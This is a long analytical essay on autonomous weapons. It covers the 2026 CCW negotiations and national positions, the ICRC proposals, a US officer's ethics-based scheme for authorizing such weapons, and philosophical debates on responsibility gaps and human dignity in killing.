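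**China** divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In a working paper it submitted to the talks in 2022, an unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, it carries out its whole task without human intervention or control, nobody can terminate it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that go beyond what humans expected. The paper implies that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, and hardly any real system does. The radar munitions don't, because they don't learn and they attack only signals that match a target profile. But they aren't clearly acceptable either, because humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. China doesn't say how it would treat weapons that fit neither category. It could therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons and give up almost nothing that it is likely to build.

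Türkiye and Israel also gave unusually clear accounts of why an earlier human decision can be enough. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters "previously authorized by a human being", which is very close to the US commission's wording. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel argued that the people responsible for an attack have already made the critical judgment when they have determined the specific target. It wanted to delete a reference to the moment of engagement. Israel's argument is convincing for a homing missile fired at a known ship, but it doesn't apply to a weapon like Israel's own Harpy when a commander sends it to search for radars that nobody has located.

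**European states** have no common position. Austria wants humans always to remain in control and wants a protocol that distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable weapons. Belgium and Ireland joined it in proposing negotiations. The United Kingdom put more weight on keeping the broad consensus of September, and its statement at the preparatory meeting didn't ask for a treaty.

The **states seeking a treaty** agree more on its legal force than on its content. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort in the autumn of 2026, but their joint proposal named no specific prohibitions or restrictions and referred negotiators to the elements agreed in September. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counts states merely open to negotiating as supporters, so it doesn't show that all 98 governments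 would reject the radar launch.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most precise position. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC asked states to keep the measures on control and add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it could be full of commuters by the time a weapon finds it. A military radar's status is much less likely to change.

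The twelve munitions would comply with both rules because their target profile is a radar signal, even though a strike may well kill the radar's crew. They could still fail the requirement that users anticipate and limit the effects if used over a town. The ICRC's rules have the advantage that inspectors could check much of them from the target profile, without establishing what a commander was thinking. But they don't specify how much a commander must know about the area, so they can't replace a standard for human judgment.

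### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. The seven states had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower alternative from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, with 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol in 2028. Support for international controls looked broad, as 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject.

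The conference ended on the morning of Saturday, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the last night, though it is openly sympathetic to the treaty's supporters and relies partly on corridor talk. A clear majority had backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. Supporters then gave up one element after another. The "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", with a presumption that it would be a protocol. They later dropped that presumption too.

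At about two in the morning, the proposed wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and that mention had been removed.

Russia was the most visible opponent, but not the only one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, while the United States favored voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

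Under the mandate the parties adopted, the experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the parties have not agreed that the instrument will be binding or that it will prohibit anything, and it may only restate existing law.

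Consensus will also apply to the decision on legal form, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Even if adopted, a protocol would bind only the states that accept it. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States did this in the 1990s, when those dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines negotiated a ban outside it. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much clearer about human control, but it might not cover the armed forces most likely to use them.

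### Is vague wording worth it?

Diplomats have a reasonable case for phrases like "context-appropriate". In a body where any member can object, a precise standard would probably have failed, leaving no common text. A flexible phrase also suits the subject, for the reason Amoroso and Tamburrini gave against a single rule for every weapon. Humanitarian law already uses open terms. It sets no figure for "excessive" civilian harm, yet armies train officers to apply the rule.

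The comparison with humanitarian law is weaker than it looks. The rule on excessive harm binds states, and a court can ask whether a commander applied it reasonably. The text on human control has no legal force so far, and no outside body is responsible for judging whether a state's idea of control is good enough. Russia wants to leave the forms of control to each state, and Türkiye has stated on record that the phrase adds nothing to existing law. One army could limit its radar munitions to half an hour over a desert while another sent them over a town for two hours, and both could report that they had exercised control. Austria warned the preparatory meeting of such a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

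The events of 2026 also suggest that vague wording produces less agreement than its defenders hope. It helped governments reach a consensus report in September, but eleven weeks later it didn't get them a mandate to negotiate. Russia reportedly objected in November to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and a softer description of human control wouldn't have removed those objections.

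Still, a vague phrase does less damage if the measures listed under it are concrete. An outsider can't check whether control was "context-appropriate", but could check whether a munition had a time limit and a boundary, whether it shut itself down without a radio signal, and how it performed in tests. Deleting "predictable" and "reliable" was therefore probably a greater loss than reshuffling "human judgment and control". Treaty supporters would do better to work on such measures than on the adjective in front of "control".

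They would also need a way to see how other states apply them. The December text only encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. A government could therefore approve the radar munitions for use over towns without having to explain to anyone how it decided.

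## The proposal that ethics should define the terms

Commanders need a more definite standard than diplomats do, and an armed force can adopt one without waiting for other countries. Ross Coffey, the US Army lieutenant colonel who criticized the commission's vagueness in 2021, wanted the Pentagon to derive its standard from ethics. He wrote his paper for a certificate in ethics and emerging military technology, and it gives his personal views.

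Coffey noticed that among the eight subjects the commission treated as emerging threats, autonomous weapons were the only one without a blueprint for action. He doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The commission made lawful use depend on human authorization and on proper design and testing, but explained neither in enough detail.
2. Law is necessary but not sufficient. Lawyers reason from precedent, and their answers tell a commander whether the military *can* use a weapon.
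3. "Proper" means "correct according to social or moral rules", a definition he takes from the Merriam-Webster dictionary.
4. Ethics is the study of such rules. It prepares people for situations that nobody has met before and deals with whether they *should* use a weapon.
5. Ethics should therefore determine who may authorize these weapons and what counts as designing and testing them properly.

The first premise is largely right, because the commission used its terms loosely. The other premises need more examination, but it helps to first see what Coffey wants people to do.

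### Duties for seven roles

Coffey assigns ethical duties to seven categories of worker. He took the categories from a workforce model that the commission had developed with two Pentagon bodies. The Defense Innovation Board's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* includes the model and gives sample jobs for each category.

| Role | Sample job | Main duties in Coffey's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | Research engineer | Foresee ethical risks in new situations and against adapting enemies; prepare for jamming, hacking and deception; develop concepts of moral agency for machines |
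| AI developer | Data engineer | Reduce bias; improve software that estimates collateral damage; use AI that can explain its output |
| Deployment specialist | AI hardware engineer | Control quality in the field; alert users to ethical problems |
| End user | F-35 pilot | Understand basic ethics; recognize that they remain accountable under humanitarian law |
| Tactical leader | Battalion commander | Master ethical decisions; practice deciding when to trust AI |
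| Strategic leader | Head of US Central Command | Decide whose consent a weapon's use requires; establish who is liable when AI performs badly; fit the weapons into deterrence |
| Support role | Military lawyer | Favor ethical companies and job candidates; know the ethics of AI |

Coffey regards tactical leaders as the "local authorizers" of these weapons, so they matter most for authorization. They must know when to trust the AI and when to question it. During testing, long before any launch, they must also tell engineers about situations the engineers wouldn't think of. An officer who has fought against mobile radars might know that their crews like to park beside clinics. Such officers also know how enemies adapt. In one scenario Coffey describes, insurgents paint markings on their own vehicles that make the software ignore them, and different markings on public buses that make it attack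 them.

This is a sensible use of experience, but the category of tactical leader is a poor guide to who may authorize an attack. The Defense Innovation Board's examples include program managers and senior intelligence analysts, who don't normally have the authority to order one, so someone still has to specify which tactical leaders may authorize what. The model is a tool for working out what staff the Pentagon needs. The board advised starting with AI projects where a failure was less likely to cost lives, such as predictive maintenance.

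Coffey gives that task to strategic leaders, who either keep the authority to use a weapon at their own level or delegate it. He also wants them to consider how much a conflict matters to the country, and distinguishes interests it would die for, kill for, or only pay for. If the United States would only kill for an interest that its enemy would die for, autonomous weapons might seem to require little sacrifice and still provoke a dangerous escalation. He offers no rule for when to delegate. In the radar example, a reasonable rule would let the commander authorize launches over empty desert but require a more senior officer to authorize launches near towns.

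End users stay accountable for the weapons they use. Coffey rejects the idea that a sufficiently autonomous machine becomes the end user itself, because only humans can bear the moral burden of killing. But he doesn't explain how accountability is split between the person who uses a weapon and the person who authorized it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) divides accountability more clearly. Developers answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators for using the system appropriately in its context, and commanders for authorizing its use. On that view, the crew that launches the twelve munitions would answer for entering the wrong coordinates, and the commander for choosing a square with a clinic in it.

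A scheme based on roles also requires the Pentagon to know who fills them. According to Defense One's *Who is an AI worker?* (2023), government auditors found that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce. This makes it harder to educate the developers and data engineers, but it is less of a problem for authorization because armies know who their commanders are.

### Whether neighboring commanders must consent

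Coffey also asks, but does not answer, how far a senior commander needs a subordinate's consent before using an autonomous weapon in the subordinate's area, and whether a neighboring commander must agree if the weapon will affect their area. Allies complicate matters because, in 2021, about twice as many countries opposed these weapons as supported them.

The best reason to ask neighboring units is that they know things the authorizer doesn't. A friendly unit beside the search area may operate a radar whose signal resembles the target profile, or may plan to drive into the area within the next two hours. This justifies consulting the neighbors, but not giving each of them a veto. Within one army, it would probably be enough to notify them and let them take objections to a shared superior. A neighbor who agrees only accepts a risk to their own troops and does not authorize the attack.

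Coalitions are harder because the partners answer to different governments and may have accepted different legal limits. According to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, Australian doctrine doesn't make clear what standard applies to a soldier who has seconds to authorize an attack recommended by a coalition partner's AI tool. Asking for the soldier's consent wouldn't help much if the soldier can't check the tool. The partners would have to agree beforehand on what they must tell each other about the tool.

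### The burden of a justified killing

Joseph Chapa's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* recounts a US drone strike in Afghanistan in early 2015. The crew was following a senior terrorist facilitator as he walked with a boy who appeared to be his son. They waited until the man was alone and killed him without harming anyone else. Then they watched the boy collect the pieces of the man's body and arrange them in the shape of a person. The pilot, who had a son of about the same age, handed over the controls and left.

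Chapa, a US Air Force major when he wrote the essay, considers the strike lawful and just. He sees it as the least terrible option because the man threatened innocent people, who had families too. But he holds that killing is morally bad even when it is right, and he uses the philosophers' term "moral remainder" for the badness that is left over. He cites a study in which 102 combat veterans identified an act that had violated their deeply held beliefs. For 32 of them, it was killing an enemy combatant. The study suggests that people can suffer such distress without having broken any rule, though it doesn't show how common the distress is among veterans in general.

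Coffey extends the burden to everyone involved, including programmers and companies, and concludes that they all need ethics education. Chapa's essay is an odd foundation for this. He was recommending philosophy as protection against moral injury, so he explicitly set aside the use of ethics to prevent future wrongs. The burden also remains after a justified killing, so a commander can't use it to tell a justified launch from an unjustified one.

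It does matter for how a person authorizes. Filler warns that confidence scores and validation steps can work as a "moral car wash", after which leaders see a killing as technically authorized and no longer as their own act. The radar munitions make it easier to see a killing this way than the drone did, because the commander never sees the strikes. A signed order would help a little, as would a duty to find out afterwards what each munition hit.

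### What a dictionary can settle

"Proper" can mean suitable or technically correct, and these senses fit "properly tested" at least as well as the moral one. Someone who asks whether an engineer properly tested a bridge cable is usually asking about loads. So the dictionary definition that Coffey chose doesn't prove that the commission was referring to moral rules, let alone indicate which ones.

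His point holds without the dictionary, however, because technical standards for weapons depend on moral choices. Engineers can estimate how often the munitions will hit the wrong thing, but that figure doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable near a town. The Pentagon's directive has the same problem. Paul Scharre (2023) points out that it once required tests and training to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, but now requires only that they "provide sufficient confidence". How much confidence is sufficient depends on who will be hurt if the weapons don't work as expected.

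Coffey tries to make "proper" more specific through four values: accountability, consent, identity and privacy. Accountability requires AI that can explain its conclusions. He uses "identity" to mean that the weapons shouldn't change how soldiers see their profession. Privacy matters mostly for the data developers use to train a system.

These values don't fit the radar munitions well. The munitions' software may be a simple matching rule that anyone can explain, and it needs no personal data. If the neighbors have agreed to the launch and the soldiers still see themselves as soldiers, the munitions satisfy all four values but can still hit the radar beside the clinic. In Coffey's scheme, humanitarian law would have to prevent that. The moral choice about acceptable risk therefore remains part of "proper", but his four values don't determine it.

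### Can and should

In his abstract, Coffey says the commission judged that these weapons "can and should" be used lawfully, but the commission wrote only "can". He largely assumes that the United States will build the weapons, so his own "should" is more about how and when to use them than whether to have them.

He draws too sharp a contrast with law, because lawyers also look ahead. NSCAI describes a Pentagon working group that analyzes the legality of weapons still under consideration. It also notes that the Red Cross has listed the United States among eight countries that review new weapons and have shared their rules for doing so. The law on proportionality concerns the harm an attacker *expects*. The law also has moral content, since the Martens clause, an old treaty provision, appeals to the public conscience.

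But an attack can be lawful and still be wrong. Coffey himself mentions that the rules of engagement can still permit lethal force after the military has achieved its objective. Suppose the commander launched the twelve munitions to protect a flight of aircraft, and the aircraft are safely home after half an hour. The enemy's radars are still military objectives, and destroying one would still bring some advantage, so the remaining strikes would probably be lawful. It is much less clear that they would justify killing anyone. A commander who considers this before launch would set the timer for half an hour, even if a lawyer had approved two hours.

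The distinction between law and ethics therefore holds, but in a weaker form. Law already covers much of what Coffey assigns to ethics, including many questions about the future, but ethics still gives commanders a reason to refuse or shorten some attacks that the law allows.

### When ethical theories disagree

Coffey recommends the ethical triangle, a method for examining a decision in terms of principles, consequences and virtues. It helps officers notice what a decision involves, but the three approaches can support different choices, so a commander can't consult "ethics" as a single authority.

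Suppose the commander could also send crewed aircraft against the radars. The aircraft would be expected to lose two crew members, and the munitions to kill one civilian (both figures are invented). Someone who only counts deaths would launch the munitions. Someone who believes that soldiers have accepted risks that civilians haven't would send the aircraft. An officer who asks what a brave and merciful commander would do could choose either. Filler notes a similar split over whether it is worse to be killed by an algorithm than by a person, even if the algorithm makes fewer mistakes.

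People who hold different ethical theories often agree about particular cases, so their disagreement is less damaging than it looks. Hardly any serious theory would permit a commander to launch munitions over a town without knowing their error rate, or to authorize a two-hour search when half an hour would be enough. Ethical reasoning can therefore rule out some authorizations with confidence. Others will remain contested, as some cases do in law, where people can disagree about what counts as "excessive" harm to civilians. Somebody with authority still has to adopt a rule for the contested cases and defend it, however well they understand ethics.

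### Education without a pass mark

Coffey's main remedy is ethics education for all seven roles. He compares ethics to literacy, which every other subject requires. He also recommends closer partnerships with private companies, because they develop most of the relevant software.

Requiring education doesn't specify what people must understand or be able to do afterward. A commander may complete a forty-hour course and still misunderstand the munitions. Coffey asks tactical leaders for "mastery" of ethical decisions but doesn't explain how anyone would recognize it. Educating operators also can't fix flaws in the weapon itself. ARI argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to deception are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It therefore proposes certification before the Pentagon awards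 a contract. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg (2021) instead took a first step toward turning ethical principles into engineering requirements.

In Coffey's defense, his scheme includes designers and testers, so he isn't relying on the operator to make up for a bad design. The people who write engineering requirements also need to be able to recognize an ethical problem. Education may be the only preparation for cases that the requirements don't cover. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue this using Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in particular circumstances. People acquire it by making decisions and reflecting on them, and can lose it if they habitually defer to software. This suggests that officers would learn more from exercises in which they have to decide whether to launch than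 from lectures.

An armed force can also turn education into a threshold by testing what people have learned. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Building Up AI Workforce* describes a plan to require validation or proof of skill from people in AI-related roles, where completing a course used to be enough. Filler proposes a suitable standard for authorizers, "epistemic competence", under which commanders who can't explain when, why and in what conditions a system is reliable haven't earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. For the radar launch, an examiner could ask how the munitions respond to decoys, which civilian transmitters have fooled them, and what happens at the edge of the search area. This would test knowledge more than character, but it is much easier to apply than "mastery", and a commander who fails shouldn't authorize the launch.

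### Moral agency for machines

One of Coffey's proposals conflicts with the rest. He argues that programming morality into AI is necessary and possible, and wants experts to develop concepts of moral agency for machines. His evidence includes work by the AI researcher Ron Arkin, who used unclassified rules of engagement and concluded that programmers could give machines some kind of ethical standard to follow in lethal actions. But Coffey also quotes a Pentagon roadmap according to which AI could not reason coherently about ethics in the range of situations armed forces may face.

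The deeper problem is Coffey's definition of a moral agent as something that can determine appropriate outcomes and answer to higher authorities for its actions. A munition that explodes on impact can't answer to anyone. If it could, a commander might reasonably share the blame with it, but the point of requiring human authorization is that a person takes responsibility. Coffey insists elsewhere that only humans carry the moral burden, but it is hard to see how a machine could be a moral agent without carrying any of it.

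In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) show how to keep the useful part of the idea. They want moral and legal limits built into a system's design, but human developers and commanders set those limits and people remain responsible. A simple example would be a radar munition that can't dive inside an excluded circle around a town. It reliably carries out a moral judgment that a person made earlier, without making one itself, so calling this "moral agency" is confusing. Annett and Giordano also want immediate human approval whenever a system designates or engages a target, so they would reject the twelve munitions however good the built-in limits were.

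### Whether existing ethical models still apply

More recent papers on military ethics mostly agree with Coffey that law isn't enough, but several ask whether older ethical models suit autonomous weapons. In *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, the chaplain and bioethicist Vincent Bain (2026) argues that the just war tradition, utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics still do. The just war tradition is a centuries-old body of thought about when war is justified and how to fight it. Bain mainly argues against writers who suggest that a future weapon could develop its own ethical framework, free of human bias and slowness. He replies that no such weapon exists and that nobody could be sure its ethics would match ours.

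That is a good reason not to let weapons write their own ethics. Bain's argument for the older models is weaker because it rests largely on their long history and on Pentagon policies that he takes to be based on them. Long use shows that people have found the models helpful, but not what the models imply for a weapon that no one can contact, and Bain doesn't work through such a case.

Filler also sees no need for new moral theories and blames any gap in accountability on institutional choices. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, question whether current frameworks are adequate. But they mostly discuss policies such as the Pentagon's directive, so they could accept the just war tradition and still want better rules. They propose that systems with clear, explainable reasoning should be authorized for combat, but this standard can't be sufficient, since a simple signal-matching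 munition would easily meet it. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, applies just war principles to a different decision, whether to resort to force at all. One such principle is that a war should have a reasonable prospect of success.

The older models can also count against a refusal to launch. Filler argues that commanders are still at fault if they choose a familiar method knowing it will do more avoidable harm than a well-constrained AI system. If the only alternative to the twelve munitions is an unguided rocket barrage on the same square, rejecting the munitions may put the people in the clinic in greater danger. The commander would then have to justify the barrage by the same standards, or call off the attack.

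## Two moral arguments for a human decision

Choosing the least harmful method may not be enough to justify a killing. Many philosophers think a human must also make the decision to kill, for two reasons. One is that somebody has to answer for deaths in war. The other is that nobody should die in an attack unless a human has considered that death. Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that these weapons could save lives, which may matter more.

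### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. Its software has recognized the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow looks for someone to charge instead and finds nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

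1. A side can fight justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. A highly autonomous weapon acts on reasons of its own, which it can revise as it learns, so neither its programming nor its orders fully determine what it does.
3. The programmers aren't responsible, provided they weren't negligent, because they could neither predict nor control the attack.
4. The commander isn't responsible, because the weapon chose the target.
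5. The machine isn't responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. Using such weapons in war is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly by appealing to respect. He argues that if nobody takes responsibility for killing people, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives, he adds, are entitled to learn who killed them and why. Another reason is practical, since courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify anyone responsible. Sparrow accepts that wars involve some accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that would routinely cause such deaths. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

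If the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the people who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility. Sparrow compares the programmers of a weapon that learns from experience to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do once the children have left home.

He argues that punishment has to cause suffering that other people would take seriously, so destroying a robot would punish it only if it could suffer in that way. But if engineers built such a robot, there would be no point in sending it to war in place of soldiers, because its death would matter as much as theirs.

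The premise about the commander is the easiest to attack. Sparrow grants that an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. He says the same about weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks the comparison fails only when a weapon really chooses its own targets. He likens such a weapon to a child soldier, who can make decisions but can't bear full responsibility for them. His argument therefore doesn't cover weapons that follow simple rules, and he considered the autonomous weapons of 2007 comparable to other long-range weapons.

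The problem extends beyond weapons. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* recounts Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument about learning machines in general, which is that people must either accept that these machines will do things for which nobody is responsible or do without them.

### A commander who accepts the risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) draw the opposite lesson from the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them. Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings these children committed, even though the children could make some decisions of their own. Similarly, someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets them drive off alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent.

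This reply works even for Sparrow's imagined aircraft. The less reason a commander has to trust a weapon's choices, the more reckless the commander is to launch it, and recklessness is a common reason to blame someone.

On Himmelreich's (2019) definition in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, a person controls an outcome if they could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and without that order it would occur in none of them. The commander of the twelve radar-hunting munitions doesn't control whether one of them strikes the radar beside the clinic, because in some similar situations it would find a different radar first. But the commander does control whether the people in the clinic face that risk, because they face it if the order is given and not otherwise. Himmelreich argues that this is enough control to make the commander responsible, at least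 in the sense of having to explain the decision and perhaps apologize for the harm.

Himmelreich sets aside the question of what the commander must know. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) answers that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon can foresee that it may make mistakes. This is true, but it is a very low standard, because anyone who uses any machine can foresee that something may go wrong. That foresight might justify blaming a commander who launched a weapon without understanding it, but a valid authorization requires much more knowledge.

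Filler also regards unpredictability as the real ethical problem, rather than machines' inability to bear responsibility. He points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that an AI system can record what information it used and which options it rejected. These records would help investigators hold commanders to account, though they would be more useful for a drone that returns than for a munition that explodes.

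*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that the holder of a prestigious office could close this gap by accepting responsibility in advance for what a machine does, even without any other connection to its actions. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that blaming the officer would be unfair, because the officer has volunteered. But it gives the victims' relatives very little, because the person they could blame couldn't explain why the machine attacked.

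Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead divides responsibility along the military chain of command. This matches how armies work and fits Simpson and Müller's view that generals and politicians often share the blame. But it risks making each person's share too small to matter.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a harder case, in which everyone, including the commander and the engineers, does what they can to foresee failures, but the weapon still carries out an indiscriminate or disproportionate attack.

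Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for such an attack. They compare weapons with bridges, which engineers must build to a "tolerance level", the reliability required after weighing the costs, the benefits and who bears the risk. If a bridge meets that level but collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, the deaths may be nobody's fault. They also discuss a malaria drug that makes a small number of patients hallucinate. The company may be justified in selling it, but is still responsible for the side effects and may owe compensation.

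On this view, the gap is in blame rather than responsibility. That seems right, and it is much less alarming than the gap Sparrow described, because bridges, drugs and artillery have it too. But it makes the choice of tolerance level extremely important. An army that tolerates one civilian death for every hundred enemy fighters has decided in advance that nobody will be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller therefore want public authorities to regulate the weapons, and hold those authorities to blame if they fail to.

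### What responsibility requires of an authorization

These replies to Sparrow succeed only if a named person accepts responsibility for the decision as a whole before the launch. Others can still answer for their own parts in it, such as the tests or the intelligence. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, suggested something similar in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He proposed allowing armed forces to use these weapons only if they assigned responsibility in advance, fitted recording devices, and reviewed the footage after every lethal use.

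The weapon's behavior must also be *foreseeable*, which means that test results have to be a good guide to what it will do in combat. A weapon that keeps learning during its mission could easily fail this requirement, because the version that attacks may differ from the version that engineers tested. A weapon with fixed software could also fail it in surroundings where nobody has tested it. Heyns also questioned whether commanders could understand complex software well enough to deserve criminal punishment for its actions. A commander needs to understand the weapon's errors more than its code, but somebody who understands the code has to explain which errors it could cause.

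Finally, the named person needs a *real chance to refuse*. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who can choose not to deploy the weapon, and whose refusal would avoid the risk. If a superior leaves the commander no choice, the superior should sign instead. One way to check whether a commander can refuse is to ask whether anyone in that post has refused or postponed a launch, and what happened to their career.

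Knowledge and the freedom to refuse were already among the five conditions for a valid authorization. The responsibility argument adds that the person who authorizes the weapon must be named. It also explains why a weapon can be too unpredictable for anyone to authorize, however senior they are.

### Considering a death before causing it

A weapon could meet all these requirements and still kill people whose deaths no human had considered. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners put this objection first, because their complaints about accuracy will no longer apply once machines can distinguish soldiers from civilians. The argument from dignity is that anyone who takes a life must weigh its value, which a machine can't do because it doesn't understand that value. On this view, a human must decide, no matter how accurate the machine is.

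Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, compares a decision to kill with a trial. A defendant has the right to have humans consider whether the rules fit the case, and even a program that always reached the correct verdict wouldn't satisfy that right. Asaro also argues that an officer can delegate the duty to decide only to another responsible human. He wants a treaty to require "an informed and considered human decision regarding those lives" whenever anyone uses lethal force. The person deciding must also have enough time, training and information.

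In his report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns argues that a human being somewhere has to decide to begin using lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. He observes that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence, which suggests that personal contact matters in grave decisions. He also worries that mercy would be lost, because soldiers sometimes behave better than the law requires, while a machine built to meet the legal minimum can't.

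The ICRC took a less strict position in 2018. It held that a weapon may have some autonomy if there is a close enough connection between the user's intent and the results of the specific attack. It isn't enough that humans developed, deployed and activated the weapon.

### Artillery and mines

Soldiers have long killed people they knew nothing about. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If those deaths are compatible with human dignity, it is hard to see why a death caused by an autonomous weapon would not be.

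Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, takes this objection seriously, even though he wants a ban. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to people, even in war, must express an attitude toward them as persons. When a machine picks the target, nobody seems to have any attitude toward the victim. But Sparrow admits that this argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away doesn't know the victims either, so ignorance of their identity can't rule out respect for them.

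Defenders of the dignity argument can accept the comparison with mines. Heyns counts the lack of a human decision among the reasons why states banned landmines, so the comparison supports his case. Artillery is a harder case. The best reply is that an officer who shells a trench has considered the people in it at that moment as a group, and has judged that they are enemy soldiers and that the attack justifies their deaths. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon over a wide area has considered only a description of the targets, and the machine detects who or what fits it.

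The difference is one of degree. Armies have also shelled road junctions at night on the chance that enemy troops were passing, and nobody considered the particular people who died there either. Anyone who accepts that practice can't reject every autonomous weapon on grounds of dignity.

Sparrow's fallback argument is that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and societies differ over what counts as mistreating the dead. He argues that most people already see killing by robot as contemptuous, and that this is enough to justify a ban. He concedes that this is a weaker foundation than critics would like. It could disappear if people got used to the weapons.

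The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) argues that even if a robot violates its victims' dignity, the violation will often be invisible, because a missile does the same damage whether a human or a computer selected the target. This makes a ban hard to enforce, but it doesn't make the killing respectful. Soldiers who mutilate a body in secret, for example, still wrong the dead person.

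### Each target, or each attack?

Asaro's version comes close to requiring a human decision on every target, since he defines an autonomous weapon as one that can start using lethal force without a "specific, conscious, and deliberate" human decision. Heyns's requirement that a human "somewhere" make the decision is less strict. A commander could decide at launch and take responsibility for the deaths that follow, provided the commander has some idea of what those deaths will be.

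Requiring a human decision on each target is too strict, because it would rule out most artillery and many guided missiles. A more defensible requirement is a human decision on each *attack*, made by someone who has considered roughly how many people will die, what they are likely to be doing there, and why the attack justifies killing them. This rules out theater-level approval and launches by commanders who haven't thought about anyone the weapon might kill.

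The requirement also applies to some weapons aimed only at objects. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles normally kills nobody, so the dignity argument hardly applies to it. But a torpedo that selects a warship on its own may kill two hundred sailors, even though its sensors detect only the sound of the engines. The ICRC therefore suggested that limits on weapons aimed at objects should depend on the risk to human life. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* allows full autonomy for some defensive weapons aimed at objects, but argues for curbing it in lethal ones.

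Still, a weapon that detects objects differs morally from one that detects people. The torpedo's software never has to determine whether a particular person may be killed. Whoever launches the torpedo makes that judgment, and can base it on what sailors on an enemy warship do.

### The case that autonomous weapons save lives

Sparrow's 2016 paper sets out the roboticist Ron Arkin's argument that robots don't get frightened or angry, will have better sensors than people, and can combine information faster. Designers can also let them take risks that a soldier wouldn't. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger did. Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave, and argues that US soldiers in Iraq often fell short of ethical standards.

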